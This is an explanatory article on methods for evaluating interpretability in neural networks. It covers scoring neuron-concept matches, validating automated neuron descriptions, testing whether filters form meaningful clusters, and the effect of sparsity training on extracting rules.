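IoU is one of many ways to score the match between a unit and a label. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, compare several of them on an imaginary unit that detects pets. The dataset has six images, of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active only on the dogs and the cat.

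| Label | Active images that fit the label | Images fitting the label that activate the unit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 0.67 |
| cat | 1 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| animal | 3 of 3 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |

Showing people a unit's top images and asking whether a label fits them measures only the first of these columns, where the broader label "animal" scores as high as "pet". Network Dissection used this kind of human check. The narrower labels "dog" and "cat" also get full marks in the next column, so IoU is the only measure that scores "pet" above all the other labels.

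Oikarinen and colleagues ran two tests on 18 scoring methods. One test removed half of a concept's labels at random, and the other added as many wrong labels as there were right ones. In each case, they checked whether the score fell. Five methods passed both tests: IoU, the closely related F1 score, correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under the precision–recall curve).

Most failures involved rarely active units, the kind that sparse layers are supposed to have. Suppose a unit is active on 10 of 10,000 images, and these are exactly the images of a concept. Wrongly labeling ten other images with the concept lowers the IoU from 1 to 0.5, but accuracy, the share of images on which unit and label agree, falls only from 1 to 0.999. The class selectivity index wasn't among the 18 methods, but it would do no better here. If the unit's activation is always 0 or 1 and the only classes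 are the concept and everything else, the ten wrong labels leave the index at 1, and removing half of the correct labels instead lowers it only to 0.999.

They also tested the methods on units whose correct label was known, such as those in a network's final layer. A method that always scored correct pairs of unit and label higher than incorrect pairs would get 1. Correlation got 0.88, IoU got 0.81, and checking only the top images got 0.67. Correlation probably did better than IoU because it uses the strength of each activation, while IoU uses only whether the activation passed a threshold.

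### Several filters for one concept

Network Dissection looks for the best concept for each filter, while *Net2Vec* starts from a concept and learns to combine all the filters in a layer to recognise it. *Net2Vec* applies the same 0.5% threshold to each filter, multiplies the resulting on-or-off maps by learned weights and adds them up. A pixel counts as part of the concept if the sum is positive. For "dog", a fur filter might have a weight of 1 and a whisker filter a weight of −1.5. A pixel where only the fur filter is active counts as dog, but one where both are active does not.

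On held-out images, the combination of filters outlined 91.6% of concepts at least as well as the best single filter in the first layer of AlexNet, an early image network, and 75.7% in the last convolutional layer. When the task was only to detect whether an image contained the concept, the figure was between 85% and 90% in every layer. On average, combinations performed two to four times as well as single filters in networks trained on labelled images, and five to six times as well in networks trained without labels.

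The number of filters needed depended on the concept. For outlining, performance peaked at 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. When a combination of filters did worse than a single filter, the concept usually had few training images or covered less than 1% of the image, so these failures are due as much to the dataset as to the network.

*Net2Vec* also argues against judging a filter by the images that activate it most. On many images of dogs, the best single filter for "dog" had an IoU of 0 because none of its activations reached the threshold. A dataset-wide IoU of 0.25 could come from a filter that overlaps moderately with every dog, or from one that outlines some dogs well and misses the others. *Net2Vec* therefore shows examples from the whole range of scores. The single filter's outlines made sense only near the top of the range, while those from the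 combination of filters were mostly recognisable even near the bottom.

Single-filter labels still have some value despite these results. From the third layer on, for about 80% of concepts, filters with a higher individual IoU also tended to get larger weights in the combination. A more serious limitation is that researchers fit these weights themselves rather than taking them from the network. A good combination shows that the layer contains the information, but later layers may combine the filters differently or not use the information at all.

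### Comparing whole distributions

Thresholds and averages both discard information about how strongly a unit responds. Unit D1 is active on every photograph, so a method that only checks whether a unit is active would count D1 as shared by dogs and cars. Its selectivity index is only 0.31, but its activations are 8 or 9 on dogs and 4 or 5 on cars, so they always distinguish the two.

The concept separability score captures this. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, collect a unit's activations separately for each of k concepts and compare the k distributions:

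score = √(JSD / log₂ k), where JSD = H(average distribution) − average of the H(distribution for each concept)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The score is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap, as with D1. For an intermediate case, suppose a unit's activation is "high" on 75% of dogs and 25% of cars, and "low" on the rest. The average of the two distributions is half high and half low, so its entropy is 1 bit. Each distribution has an entropy of 0.81 bits, so the divergence is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19 and the score is √0.19, or 0.43.

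Fereidouni and colleagues averaged this score over all the neurons they studied in a layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, and over the elements of sparse autoencoders trained on it. On a dataset with 14 topics, the average was 0.405 for the model's neurons, 0.621 for an autoencoder with about 16,000 elements, and 0.680 for one with about 65,000. The order was the same on all five datasets.

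Some of that difference may come from how rarely autoencoder elements are active. The method gives a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept, so an element that fires on a single sentence in the dataset would count as perfectly separable. A unit can also score high while responding to several concepts. For example, a neuron with activations of 1, 2, 3 and 4 on four different topics would score 1. Like the class selectivity index, the score covers only the categories in the dataset.

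Fereidouni and colleagues also tested how the activations affect the model, which most work on matching does not do. They tried to remove one concept while leaving the others intact, by weakening each activation according to how likely it was to come from that concept. This was more precise with autoencoder elements than with neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched the relevant units off entirely, autoencoder elements did better in only 19 of 40, so the advantage depended on using the strength of the activation.

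### Predicting activity from a written description

A written description can name any concept, without a fixed list of labels. Usually a language model writes it after seeing examples that activate the unit. To test the description, researchers give it to another model and have that model predict the unit's activity on new inputs from the description alone. In *simulation*, the model predicts the activation at every token, and researchers compare the predictions with the real values. In *detection*, the model predicts only whether a passage activates the unit.

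Simulation also works for images. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) used a model that matches images with text to predict a neuron's activation from its label. It found that labels from Network Dissection and several later methods predicted activations poorly. Poor predictions are plausible for labels chosen to fit the top 0.5% of activations, because the predictions must also be accurate for the other 99.5%.

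The choice of test inputs can hide a bad description. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a unit that responds to "stop" only in some contexts, so a description that mentions just "stop" would be too broad. Many studies test descriptions on a mixture of inputs, half of them the ones that activate the unit most strongly and half chosen at random. In the strongest inputs, every "stop" is in a context that activates the unit, and a small random sample may contain no "stop" at all, so the test may not show that the description is too broad. In Oikarinen and colleagues' tests, correlation detected overly broad descriptions when they sampled inputs evenly, but often failed to when they used this mixture.

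The strongest recent results come from Tigges and colleagues, who had AI agents experiment on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and describe each neuron. Given a description, a judge model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Simulated activations recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from switching a neuron off. If switching it off raised the loss by 0.10, and 0.08 of that was recoverable, the simulation would recover about 0.058. The agents could also use the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

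The simulation result is the more informative of the two percentages because it measures whether the predicted activations can serve the same function in the model as the neuron's real ones. But it applies only when the neuron is strongly active. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions are less precise for weaker activations.

An accuracy of 95% against random text is also less impressive than it sounds if the neuron is rarely active. Suppose a neuron is active in one passage in 1,000, and the judge is wrong 5% of the time on both active and inactive passages. Out of 100,000 passages, the judge would flag 95 of the 100 active ones but also 4,995 inactive ones, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages would activate the neuron. Random text is also an easy comparison because it contains few near misses, such as "stop" in a context that doesn't activate the neuron.

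Results can also change with the dataset. In a reply to Tigges and colleagues, testingthewaters asks which texts they used and suggests testing the descriptions on gibberish, on prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. A description that works on ordinary text might fail on these.

A description can predict perfectly when a neuron activates and still leave out how the neuron affects the model's output. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that adds "John" to the output in two unrelated contexts, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when this neuron activates doesn't mention "John". Someone who compared only the inputs would probably conclude that the neuron responds to two unrelated things, and would miss that it has the same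 effect on the output in both cases.

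## How can one tell whether filters form groups by meaning?

Matching single filters to concepts gives each filter a label, but semantic clustering is a claim about how the filters of a layer relate to each other. The usual way to test it has four steps:

1. Measure how similar each pair of filters is.
2. Use the similarities to divide the filters into groups.
3. Check that the groups are tighter than chance would produce.
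4. Compare the groups with concept labels.

Only the last step involves concepts. A layer can pass the first three with groups that mean nothing to a person.

### Similarity between two filters

The comparison that takes the least computation uses the filters' weights. Cosine similarity multiplies two filters' weights entry by entry, adds up the products and divides the sum by the product of the two weight vectors' lengths. Two filters with the same pattern of weights score 1, even if one has weights ten times as large. This comparison needs no images, but filters with different weights can still respond to the same things. For example, one filter might take input only from the first channel of the previous layer, with weights (1, 0), and another only from the second, with weights (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is 0, but both filters respond to wheels if both channels do.

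Correlating activations over many images avoids this problem. In layer D, the earlier example with dogs and cars, filters D1 and D2 both prefer dogs and have a correlation of 0.94. D1 and D3 have a correlation of −1 because their activations add up to 13 on every photograph.

Some grouping methods can't use negative similarities, and the way researchers remove them can change which filters count as similar. *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (Shen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) adds 1 to the correlation, which gives 1.94 for D1 and D2 and 0 for D1 and D3. *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hod, Filan and colleagues, 2021) squares a rank correlation, which uses the order of the activations rather than their size. The rank correlation of D1 and D2 is 0.8, so its square is 0.64, while D1 and D3 get (−1)² = 1. This makes the dog filter D1 more similar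 to the car filter D3 than to the other dog filter, D2. Squaring makes sense for finding filters that deal with the same distinction, but not for finding filters that respond to the same concept.

A third option is to compare where in the image two filters are active. Varshneya and colleagues pass each feature map through an S-shaped function that turns every value into a number between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the filter is active at that position. The distance between two such maps, ψ₁ and ψ₂, is

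D = 2‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖ / (‖ψ₁‖ + ‖ψ₂‖ + ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the sum of the absolute values. If the maps contain only zeros and ones, ‖ψ₁ − ψ₂‖ counts the positions where exactly one filter is active. That is the union of the two regions minus their intersection, and the denominator is twice the union, so D equals 1 − IoU.

For values between 0 and 1, D is a soft version of the same distance. The maps (0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) have sums of 2 and 1.2, and their differences add up to 0.8, so D = 1.6/4 = 0.4. Rounding the maps to zeros and ones first would give 0.5. The soft distance is smaller because the low values also count as overlap. Two filters at 0.1 everywhere have a distance of 0 although neither responds to anything, so rarely active filters can seem similar because of the images on which both are inactive.

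### Dividing the filters into groups

*k-means* treats each filter as a point, for example its column in the activation table. One chooses the number of groups, k, and the method starts with k centres. It assigns each filter to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its filters, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. *Hierarchical clustering* starts with each filter in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups, so one can choose the number of groups afterwards.

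*Spectral clustering* treats the similarities as links of different strengths and looks for a division that cuts few strong links. It approximately minimises the normalised cut, or n-cut. To calculate the n-cut, one divides the total strength of the links leaving each group by the total strength of all its members' links, then adds up these fractions.

Suppose four filters form two groups, F1 with F2 and F3 with F4. Filters in the same group have a similarity of 0.8, and filters in different groups have a similarity of 0.1. Each filter's similarities to the others add up to 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 1, so each group's total is 2. The four similarities between the groups add up to 0.4, so the n-cut is 0.4/2 + 0.4/2 = 0.4. Grouping F1 with F3 and F2 with F4 would separate the most similar filters and raise the n-cut to 1.8. Shen and colleagues train networks with a loss equivalent to the n-cut.

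The links can also come directly from the network's weights. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) links units in adjacent layers by the absolute value of the weight between them, or, for two convolutional filters, by the sum of the absolute weights that connect them. It then applies spectral clustering to the whole network. The calculation uses no images. Filters in the same layer have no direct link, so they join the same group only if they connect strongly to the same units in neighbouring layers.

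### Tighter than chance

The most common score for how tight and well separated the groups are is the silhouette. For each filter, let a be its average distance from the other members of its group, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The silhouette is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

and the score for the grouping is the average over all filters. It runs from −1 to 1. If distance is 1 minus similarity, each of the four filters above has a = 0.2 and b = 0.9, so s = 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. Pairing F1 with F3 and F2 with F4 gives a = 0.9 and b = 0.55, and s falls to −0.39.

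Researchers also use the silhouette to choose the number of groups. *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) clusters the image patches that activate a neuron, trying two to five groups and keeping the number with the highest silhouette score.

Clustering methods return groups even if the data have none, and picking the best of several groupings raises the score further. A high silhouette should therefore be compared with the silhouette of shuffled data. One can shuffle each filter's activations across the images independently, which preserves how often and how strongly each filter responds but destroys any relation between filters. The whole procedure, including the choice of k, then has to be repeated on the shuffled data.

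Filan and colleagues did the equivalent for weights. They shuffled the weights within each layer, clustered the shuffled network and compared its n-cut with the original's. They used 12 groups, so dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's link weight that leaves the group. These are the results for four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

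| Network | n-cut | Average n-cut after shuffling | Link weight leaving the group | After shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| ResNet-18 | 7.90 | 8.51 | 65.8% | 70.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34.4% | 34.9% |
| Inception-V3 | 2.91 | 2.94 | 24.2% | 24.5% |

All six ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, so the groups aren't a product of chance. But the differences are small. In VGG-16, the difference is about 22 times the standard deviation of the shuffles, yet nearly two thirds of the link weight still leaves the group. Inception-V3 looks much more modular than the others, but so do its shuffled versions, which Filan and colleagues attribute to how its designers arranged its layers.

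Smaller networks often failed the test. With ordinary training on handwritten digits, none of five small convolutional networks had a lower n-cut than all 50 of its shuffled versions. A version of VGG-16 trained on small photographs had an average n-cut of 8.2, compared with 3.8 after shuffling, so training had made it much less clusterable than a random arrangement of the same weights. When the network was trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and most of its weights were pruned, its average n-cut was 6.3, compared with 8.0 after shuffling.

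The number of groups can also determine the result. In pruned, fully connected networks trained on digits without dropout, all ten runs beat all their shuffles when the networks were divided into seven groups, but none did with two groups.

Filan and colleagues also trained fully connected networks on 3,000 images of random pixels with random labels. The ten networks trained without dropout all memorised the labels, and each was more clusterable than every one of its shuffles. Their average n-cut was 8.75, against 9.15 after shuffling. The same kind of network trained on real digits had 8.88, against 9.18 after shuffling. Random pixels depict no objects, so a network can develop clear groups of units without any concepts for them to represent.

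### Agreement with concept labels

The fourth step requires a label for each filter, from Network Dissection or a similar method. Each group then gets the most common label among its filters, and *purity* is the share of filters whose label matches their group's. If F1 and F2 are wheel filters and F3 and F4 are dog filters, the purity is 1. If F1 and F3 are the wheel filters, each group contains one wheel filter and one dog filter, and the purity is 0.5. The silhouette is 0.78 in both cases because it doesn't use the labels.

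Purity tends to be higher when groups are smaller, and it is always 1 if every filter is alone in its group. The adjusted Rand index avoids this problem. It measures how often the grouping and the labels agree on whether two filters belong together, corrected for the agreement expected by chance. It is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random grouping. For the four filters, it is 1 with the first set of labels and −0.5 with the second. If each filter is in its own group, it is 0 with either set.

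Another option is normalised mutual information (NMI), which measures how much information the groups give about the labels. NMI depends somewhat on the number of groups, although *Transformation of Biological Networks into Images via Semantic Cartography for Visual Interpretation* (2025) describes it as insensitive to that number. For example, if two filters are labelled "wheel" and two "dog", putting each filter in its own group gives an NMI of 0.67. An adjusted version corrects this to 0.

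*Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025) uses both adjusted scores to test groups of skills rather than units. It groups the skills of language models with Louvain, a method that finds communities in a network, and compares the communities with a predefined list of cognitive functions. Both scores stayed near zero at every level of pruning, so the communities matched the functions no better than random groups would.

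Hod and colleagues tested groups of units more directly, by examining what they do. They clustered several image networks by weights or by activations, and compared the part of each group that lay in one layer with 19 random sets of the same size from that layer. For the weight-based groups in VGG-16, switching off a group lowered accuracy by roughly 1.5 times as much as switching off a random set. The gap between the most and least affected class was about a third smaller than for random sets, whereas groups that corresponded to classes should mainly lower accuracy on a few of them. Tests for class-specific groups found significant effects in almost none of the networks.

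The groups did better on a test without class labels. Hod and colleagues generated images to activate all the units in a set as strongly as possible. In VGG-16, the images for weight-based groups reached activations about 9 to 16% higher than those for random sets. In a smaller network with activation-based groups, the activations were about twice as high, partly because the groups were formed from units with related activations. If a single image can activate a whole group, the group's units probably respond to related visual features, though the score doesn't identify those features. A group that responds to fur could pass this test but fail the one for classes, because removing it would make the network worse at recognizing dogs, cats and bears.

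Exact agreement with labels is also a strict standard. The adjusted Rand index treats a group of wolf and fox filters as no better than a group of wolf and bus filters. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) uses a graded score, which measures how close the names of the neurons' preferred classes are in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each class, it then ranks the others by closeness, because the raw similarities are unevenly distributed. But CLIP learned from images and their captions, so it may also treat things as close because they often appear together.

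### Wheels and car windows

Suppose a layer has one filter for wheels and one for car windows, and 100 of 1,000 photographs show cars. Each part is visible in 90 of the car photographs, both are visible in 81, and neither appears in the other 900 photographs. If each filter is on when its part is visible and off otherwise, the two filters have a correlation of 0.89 over the whole dataset. Any of the clustering methods would probably put them in the same group.

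Shuffling doesn't expose the problem because the correlation is real. Class labels don't either, since both filters respond most strongly to the class "car". Labels for parts would show that the filters differ only if they include "wheel" and "window".

One control is to recalculate the correlation using only the car photographs. Each part is visible in 90% of them, and both are visible in 81%, which is what we would expect if the two were unrelated (90% × 90% = 81%). The correlation falls from 0.89 to 0, so the filters were in the same group only because both parts belong to cars.

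A more direct control uses images that separate the parts, such as bicycles, which have wheels but no car windows. One can also cover the wheels in a photograph of a car and check whether the window filter's activation changes. If it does, the activation depends partly on the wheels, and the window and wheel filters have more in common than their labels suggest. Comparing where the filters are active also helps, since wheels and windows are in different places, but it helps less in late layers, where each position in a feature map depends on a large part of the image.

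The definition of semantic clustering allows closely related concepts, and some people would accept "car parts" as a meaningful group. The same reasoning would also group surfboards with the sea. The controls show whether a group's label still predicts its activity when the usual scene changes.

The same problem arises with topics in language models. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) grouped about 16,000 sparse autoencoder elements from Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each pair of elements was active in the same block of 256 tokens, across 50,000 documents, and applied spectral clustering to the counts. When they made two groups, one was active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English text. When they made three, the English group split into one for short messages and dialogue and one mostly for scientific papers.

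These groups correspond to kinds of document. An element for closing brackets and one for the names of programming functions would probably be in the same group, although they represent different things. Using blocks of 256 tokens makes this likely, because two elements can be linked even if they are never active on the same token.

Li, Michaud and colleagues also grouped the elements by the directions they represent in the model's activations, without using the counts. The agreement between the two groupings was 954 standard deviations above what randomly permuted labels would give. Chance can't explain this, but with thousands of elements even a modest agreement can be many standard deviations above chance. The comparison also doesn't separate meaning from context, since elements for the same kind of document could have similar directions for either reason.

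### Groups by shape, strength and label

Clusters in trained networks can also reflect the shape of the filters' weights rather than what the units respond to. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) studied depthwise convolutions, in which each small block of weights, or kernel, reads only one channel of the layer before. They trained an autoencoder to compress each of more than a million 7 × 7 kernels into a single number between 0 and 1, then looked at the kernel shapes it produced from different numbers. Ten patterns covered most of the kernels. They included a bright centre with a dark surround, the reverse, edge-like versions of both, and crosses.

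A kernel counted as belonging to a pattern if its cosine similarity to one of the autoencoder's reconstructions was above 0.7. That was true of 97% of the kernels in one version of ConvNeXt V2 and 57% in ConvMixer. The patterns appeared even in the deepest layers, while the kernels of ordinary convolutional networks had no visible structure there.

The "semantic labels" that Babaiee and colleagues give to the patterns describe shapes. A kernel with a bright centre responds to an isolated spot in whatever channel it reads. That spot could be a small patch of fur if the channel represents fur, or a single wheel if it represents wheels. Two kernels in the same cluster can therefore respond to different concepts.

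In *NEAT* (2025), Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra used k-means to cluster the neurons of the language model GPT-2 large. They averaged the model's internal states over example sentences to get one vector for a concept, such as male or female stereotypes, and fed that vector into the model. They then clustered the neurons using only each neuron's activation on that vector. Neurons with activations of 2.0 and 2.1 will usually be in the same cluster, even if they respond to different things in ordinary text, so the clusters group neurons by activation strength.

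Kavuri and colleagues tested the clusters on short biographies. The unmodified model gave the right gender for 98% of the men and 95% of the women. Switching off 11 individually chosen "male" neurons cut accuracy on men to 5% and raised accuracy on women to 99%. Switching off clusters lowered accuracy for both genders in all nine settings, so the clusters were less specific to one gender than the individually chosen neurons.

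The size of the effect is harder to interpret. In the most damaging setting, accuracy was 17% for men and 10% for women. The model's answer is the gender with the higher probability, so if it had lost the information, the two accuracies should add up to about 100%. A total of 27% would mean that it systematically swapped the genders, which Kavuri and colleagues don't explain.

In *NeuronEye*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) grouped the elements of a sparse autoencoder by the meaning of their labels. They trained the autoencoder on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that answers questions about images, and had another AI model write a short label for each element after seeing the image patches that activated it most. They then turned the labels into vectors and used hierarchical clustering to sort the elements into 64 groups. High agreement between these groups and the labels would not show that the elements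 form groups by meaning, because the groups were made from the labels.

The useful test is whether the groups improve performance on another task. The system selects groups relevant to a question and strengthens their activity in the matching parts of the image. This raised accuracy on a set of visual reasoning questions from 78.5% to 80.9%, while randomly assigned groups gave 78.6%. The labels therefore contain information about the filters. But a random group has no topic to match to a question, so it would probably fail here even if the network had no natural groups. The result is stronger evidence that the labels are informative than that the network organises its filters this way.

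### Distance on the grid

None of these scores depends on a unit's position. For networks whose units are arranged on a grid, a layout score relates the similarity of two units to the distance between them. If the four filters stand in a row in the order F1, F2, F3, F4, similar filters are one step apart and dissimilar filters are two steps apart on average. In the order F1, F3, F2, F4, similar filters are two steps apart and dissimilar filters are 1.5 steps apart on average. The silhouette is 0.78 for both orders.

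The most common layout score is Moran's I, which comes from the study of geographical data. It takes one value per unit, such as how strongly the unit prefers faces, and checks whether neighbours have similar values. *TopoLM* (2024), which describes a language model with units on a grid, gives it as

I = (N/W) · Σ wᵢⱼ(xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where N is the number of units, xᵢ is the value of unit i, x̄ is the average value, wᵢⱼ is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other pairs, and W is the sum of all the wᵢⱼ. The first sum covers all pairs of units, in both orders. Four units in a row with values 1, 1, 0, 0 score 0.33, while 1, 0, 1, 0 scores −1. In a large layer, a random arrangement scores about 0.

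*TopoLM* counts units as neighbours if they touch at an edge or a corner. It also warns against setting weak values to zero before calculating the score, because this creates patches of zeros that make the layout look smoother than it is.

An ordinary network has no grid, so *Topographic Constraints Shape Brain-Like Component Structure in Auditory Models* (2025) assigns each layer's units to positions before calculating Moran's I. For a network trained without a spatial term, those positions are arbitrary, so a score near 0 is not evidence against groups. When AlKhamissi and colleagues left out the spatial term, units selective for the same category were scattered instead of forming patches. The difference in Moran's I was much smaller for higher cognitive functions than for vision and hearing. The evidence for units selective for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people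 think, was also weaker because none passed the statistical threshold used for the other categories.

Neighbours can be similar without forming a patch. *Beyond topography* compares two spatial terms for image networks. The term that made neighbours' weights similar produced smooth patches, and Moran's I rose with the term's strength. The term that made neighbours' activations similar produced many pairs of strongly correlated units among more weakly correlated ones, because such pairs were enough to satisfy it. Telling pairs from patches requires measuring how similarity changes over several grid steps, not just between neighbours.

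A good layout score also doesn't show that neighbouring units work together. Ranka and colleagues tested this by taking the 16 units most active for a target class and replacing their activations on an image of another class with those from an image of the target class. In ordinary networks, this changed the output 1.68 times as much as doing the same to 16 random units. With the strongest spatial term, the ratio was 2.79. But they chose the 16 units by activity rather than position, and the spatial term had brought these units only slightly closer together. The ratio mostly shows that units which respond strongly to a class matter more for that class. A test of layout would compare 16 adjacent units with 16 scattered ones that are equally active.

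## What happens when a network is trained to be sparse?

Ordinary training rewards a network only for correct output, so any sparsity in its layers is a by-product. Researchers who want more sparsity penalise activations, keep only the strongest ones or make units compete. These methods usually make activity sparser, but how much more interpretable the network becomes depends on the method as well as the amount of sparsity.

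### Penalties, winners and competition

The simplest penalty adds λ · Σ|aᵢ| to the loss. With λ = 0.01, an activation of 3 adds 0.03 to the loss, so training lowers that activation unless it reduces the error by more than 0.03. Training can also reduce the penalty without making the activations sparser, by halving them and doubling the next layer's weights. Kasioumis and colleagues therefore recommend penalising those weights too, although doing so made no significant difference in their preliminary experiments.

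A related penalty, called expected activation sparsity regularisation (EASR), keeps average activation close to a low target. The target doesn't by itself make a unit selective, because an average of 0.05 over 100 images can come from five activations of 1 or from a hundred activations of 0.05.

*k-winners-take-all* keeps the k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, (3, 1, 2, 0.5) becomes (3, 0, 2, 0). This limits the number of active units directly, but the same two units could be the largest on every input. A unit that is never among the k largest has no effect on the output, so its weights get no gradient and it can stay dead. A variant called Duty Cycle boosts units that haven't been active recently.

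Competition is a softer version of the same idea, in which strong units reduce the activity of weaker ones without fixing how many stay active.

### Elite BackProp

Most of these methods don't specify which inputs should activate which units. Elite BackProp does, using the class labels of the images. It trains a network so that all images of a class activate the same few filters, the class's "elite". During training it repeats four steps:

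1. Average each filter's feature map on an image, and add the result to that filter's running total for the image's class.
2. Rank the filters by their totals for each class.
3. Make the top K filters the elite of that class.
4. Penalise activity in all other filters on images of that class.

The penalty is

R = Σᵢ Σⱼ (1 − p_jc) · A_ij

where A_ij is the activation of filter j on image i, and c is the image's class. For elite filters, p_jc is 1, so they cost nothing. For the others, p_jc = 1 − D_jc/D_Kc, where D_jc is the filter's running total and D_Kc is the total of the weakest elite filter. The network then minimises its usual classification loss plus λR.

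Suppose five filters have totals of 100, 80, 40, 20 and 0 for the class "highway", and K is 2. Their penalty weights, 1 − p, are 0, 0, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. If a highway image activates them at 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0, the penalty is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25.

Kasioumis and colleagues call p the probability that a filter is active for a class, but p is lower for more active filters. The filter with a total of 20 has a p of 0.75, while the one with 40 has a p of 0.5. The penalty is heaviest on filters that narrowly miss being exempt from it. A filter with a total of 79 would have a penalty weight of 0.99, while the one with 80 has none, so a small early lead can decide which filters become exempt.

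A filter can belong to several elites, and the method is meant to encourage this. If trees appear in three classes, the network can use one tree filter for all of them instead of three. But the penalty uses only class labels and has no information about trees, so a filter can become part of a class's elite by responding to any pattern common in images of that class.

### From filters to rules

Kasioumis and colleagues tested the method on a VGG-16 network already trained on ImageNet. They applied the penalty to its last convolutional layer, which has 512 filters, and trained the whole network further on two small datasets. One has 10,444 training images of roads in three classes (forest road, highway and street). The other has 3,341 training images of animals in six classes, taken from Pascal VOC, a collection of labelled photographs.

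They then tried to replace the network's decisions with readable rules. They converted each filter's activation to on or off and trained a decision tree, which classifies an image by a series of yes-or-no questions about the filters. Each path through the tree is a rule, such as "if filters A and C are active and B is not, the image shows a highway". The number of terms is the number of different filters that appear in the rules.

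The tree learns to predict the network's outputs, not the true labels. Its *fidelity* is the share of images on which its prediction matches the network's. If the network misclassifies a street as a highway, a faithful tree also labels it "highway".

These results on the road data are averages over three runs. The Sparseout method randomly drops units during training and penalises activations.

| Method | Hoyer | Terms | Rules | Fidelity | Network accuracy |
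|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 0.929 | 12 | 36 | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| EASR | 0.927 | 19 | 36 | 84.4% | 88.9% |
| Duty Cycle | 0.741 | 28 | 39 | 87.1% | 89.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.644 | 31 | 45 | 86.5% | 89.3% |
| Sparseout | 0.633 | 36 | 46 | 84.8% | 89.0% |
| No sparsity method | 0.559 | 44 | 56 | 82.4% | 87.5% |

In a layer of 512 filters, about six equally active filters would give a Hoyer score of 0.93, and about 110 would give 0.56. Elite BackProp therefore made activity much sparser, and the network was slightly more accurate than the untreated one.

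EASR made the layer just as sparse, but its rules had 19 terms instead of 12, and their fidelity was 5.5 percentage points lower. Its fidelity was also lower than that of Duty Cycle and k-winners-take-all, which left the layer much less sparse.

The pattern is clearer on the animal photographs:

| Method | Hoyer | Terms | Rules | Fidelity | Network accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite BackProp | 0.861 | 26 | 32 | 72.7% | 89.2% |
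| EASR | 0.731 | 42 | 41 | 59.3% | 87.9% |
| Duty Cycle | 0.619 | 44 | 58 | 67.3% | 87.5% |
| Sparseout | 0.488 | 39 | 51 | 68.3% | 92.2% |
| k-winners-take-all | 0.483 | 48 | 53 | 71.2% | 91.9% |
| No sparsity method | 0.454 | 54 | 63 | 57.7% | 86.5% |

Here k-winners-take-all barely changed the Hoyer score but raised fidelity by 13.5 points, almost as much as Elite BackProp did. EASR raised the Hoyer score far more but raised fidelity by less than two points.

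On the road data, sparser layers always give fewer terms, and on the animal data Sparseout is the only exception. Fidelity doesn't follow sparsity in the same way, so sparsity alone doesn't predict the overall gain. It probably also matters whether a filter's activity depends on the class, since the tree has to predict classes.

Some evidence favours sparsity itself. As K increased, Elite BackProp produced less sparse layers, more terms and lower fidelity, until its results resembled those of the other methods. But K also controls how strictly the method ties filters to classes, so changing it doesn't separate the two explanations. The tables don't fully separate them either. Kasioumis and colleagues chose each method's settings mainly by accuracy, and the methods ended up at different levels of sparsity, except for Elite BackProp and EASR on the road data, which were close.

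Sparse activity may also help when filter activations are converted to "on" or "off". *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (2025) points out that this conversion loses information because the original training didn't prepare the filters for it. If a filter's activations on four images are 0, 0, 9 and 8, calling the last two "on" loses little information. If they are 4, 5, 6 and 7, any cut-off between them separates images on which the filter responded almost equally.

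### What a short set of rules is worth

Short rules aren't necessarily good explanations. If a network had a single filter for each class, a tree could match it perfectly with the shortest possible rules, such as "if the highway filter is active, the image is a highway", but these wouldn't explain how the network recognises highways. Elite BackProp, with 25 elite filters per class, is far from this extreme, but its penalty trains filters to follow the class labels. A test that predicts classes from filters therefore favours it over methods that don't use the labels.

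Even the best set of rules isn't very short. The tree for the road data combines twelve terms into 36 rules with up to about six conditions each. The best tree for the animal data disagrees with the network on more than a quarter of the images, so its rules often describe a decision the network didn't make.

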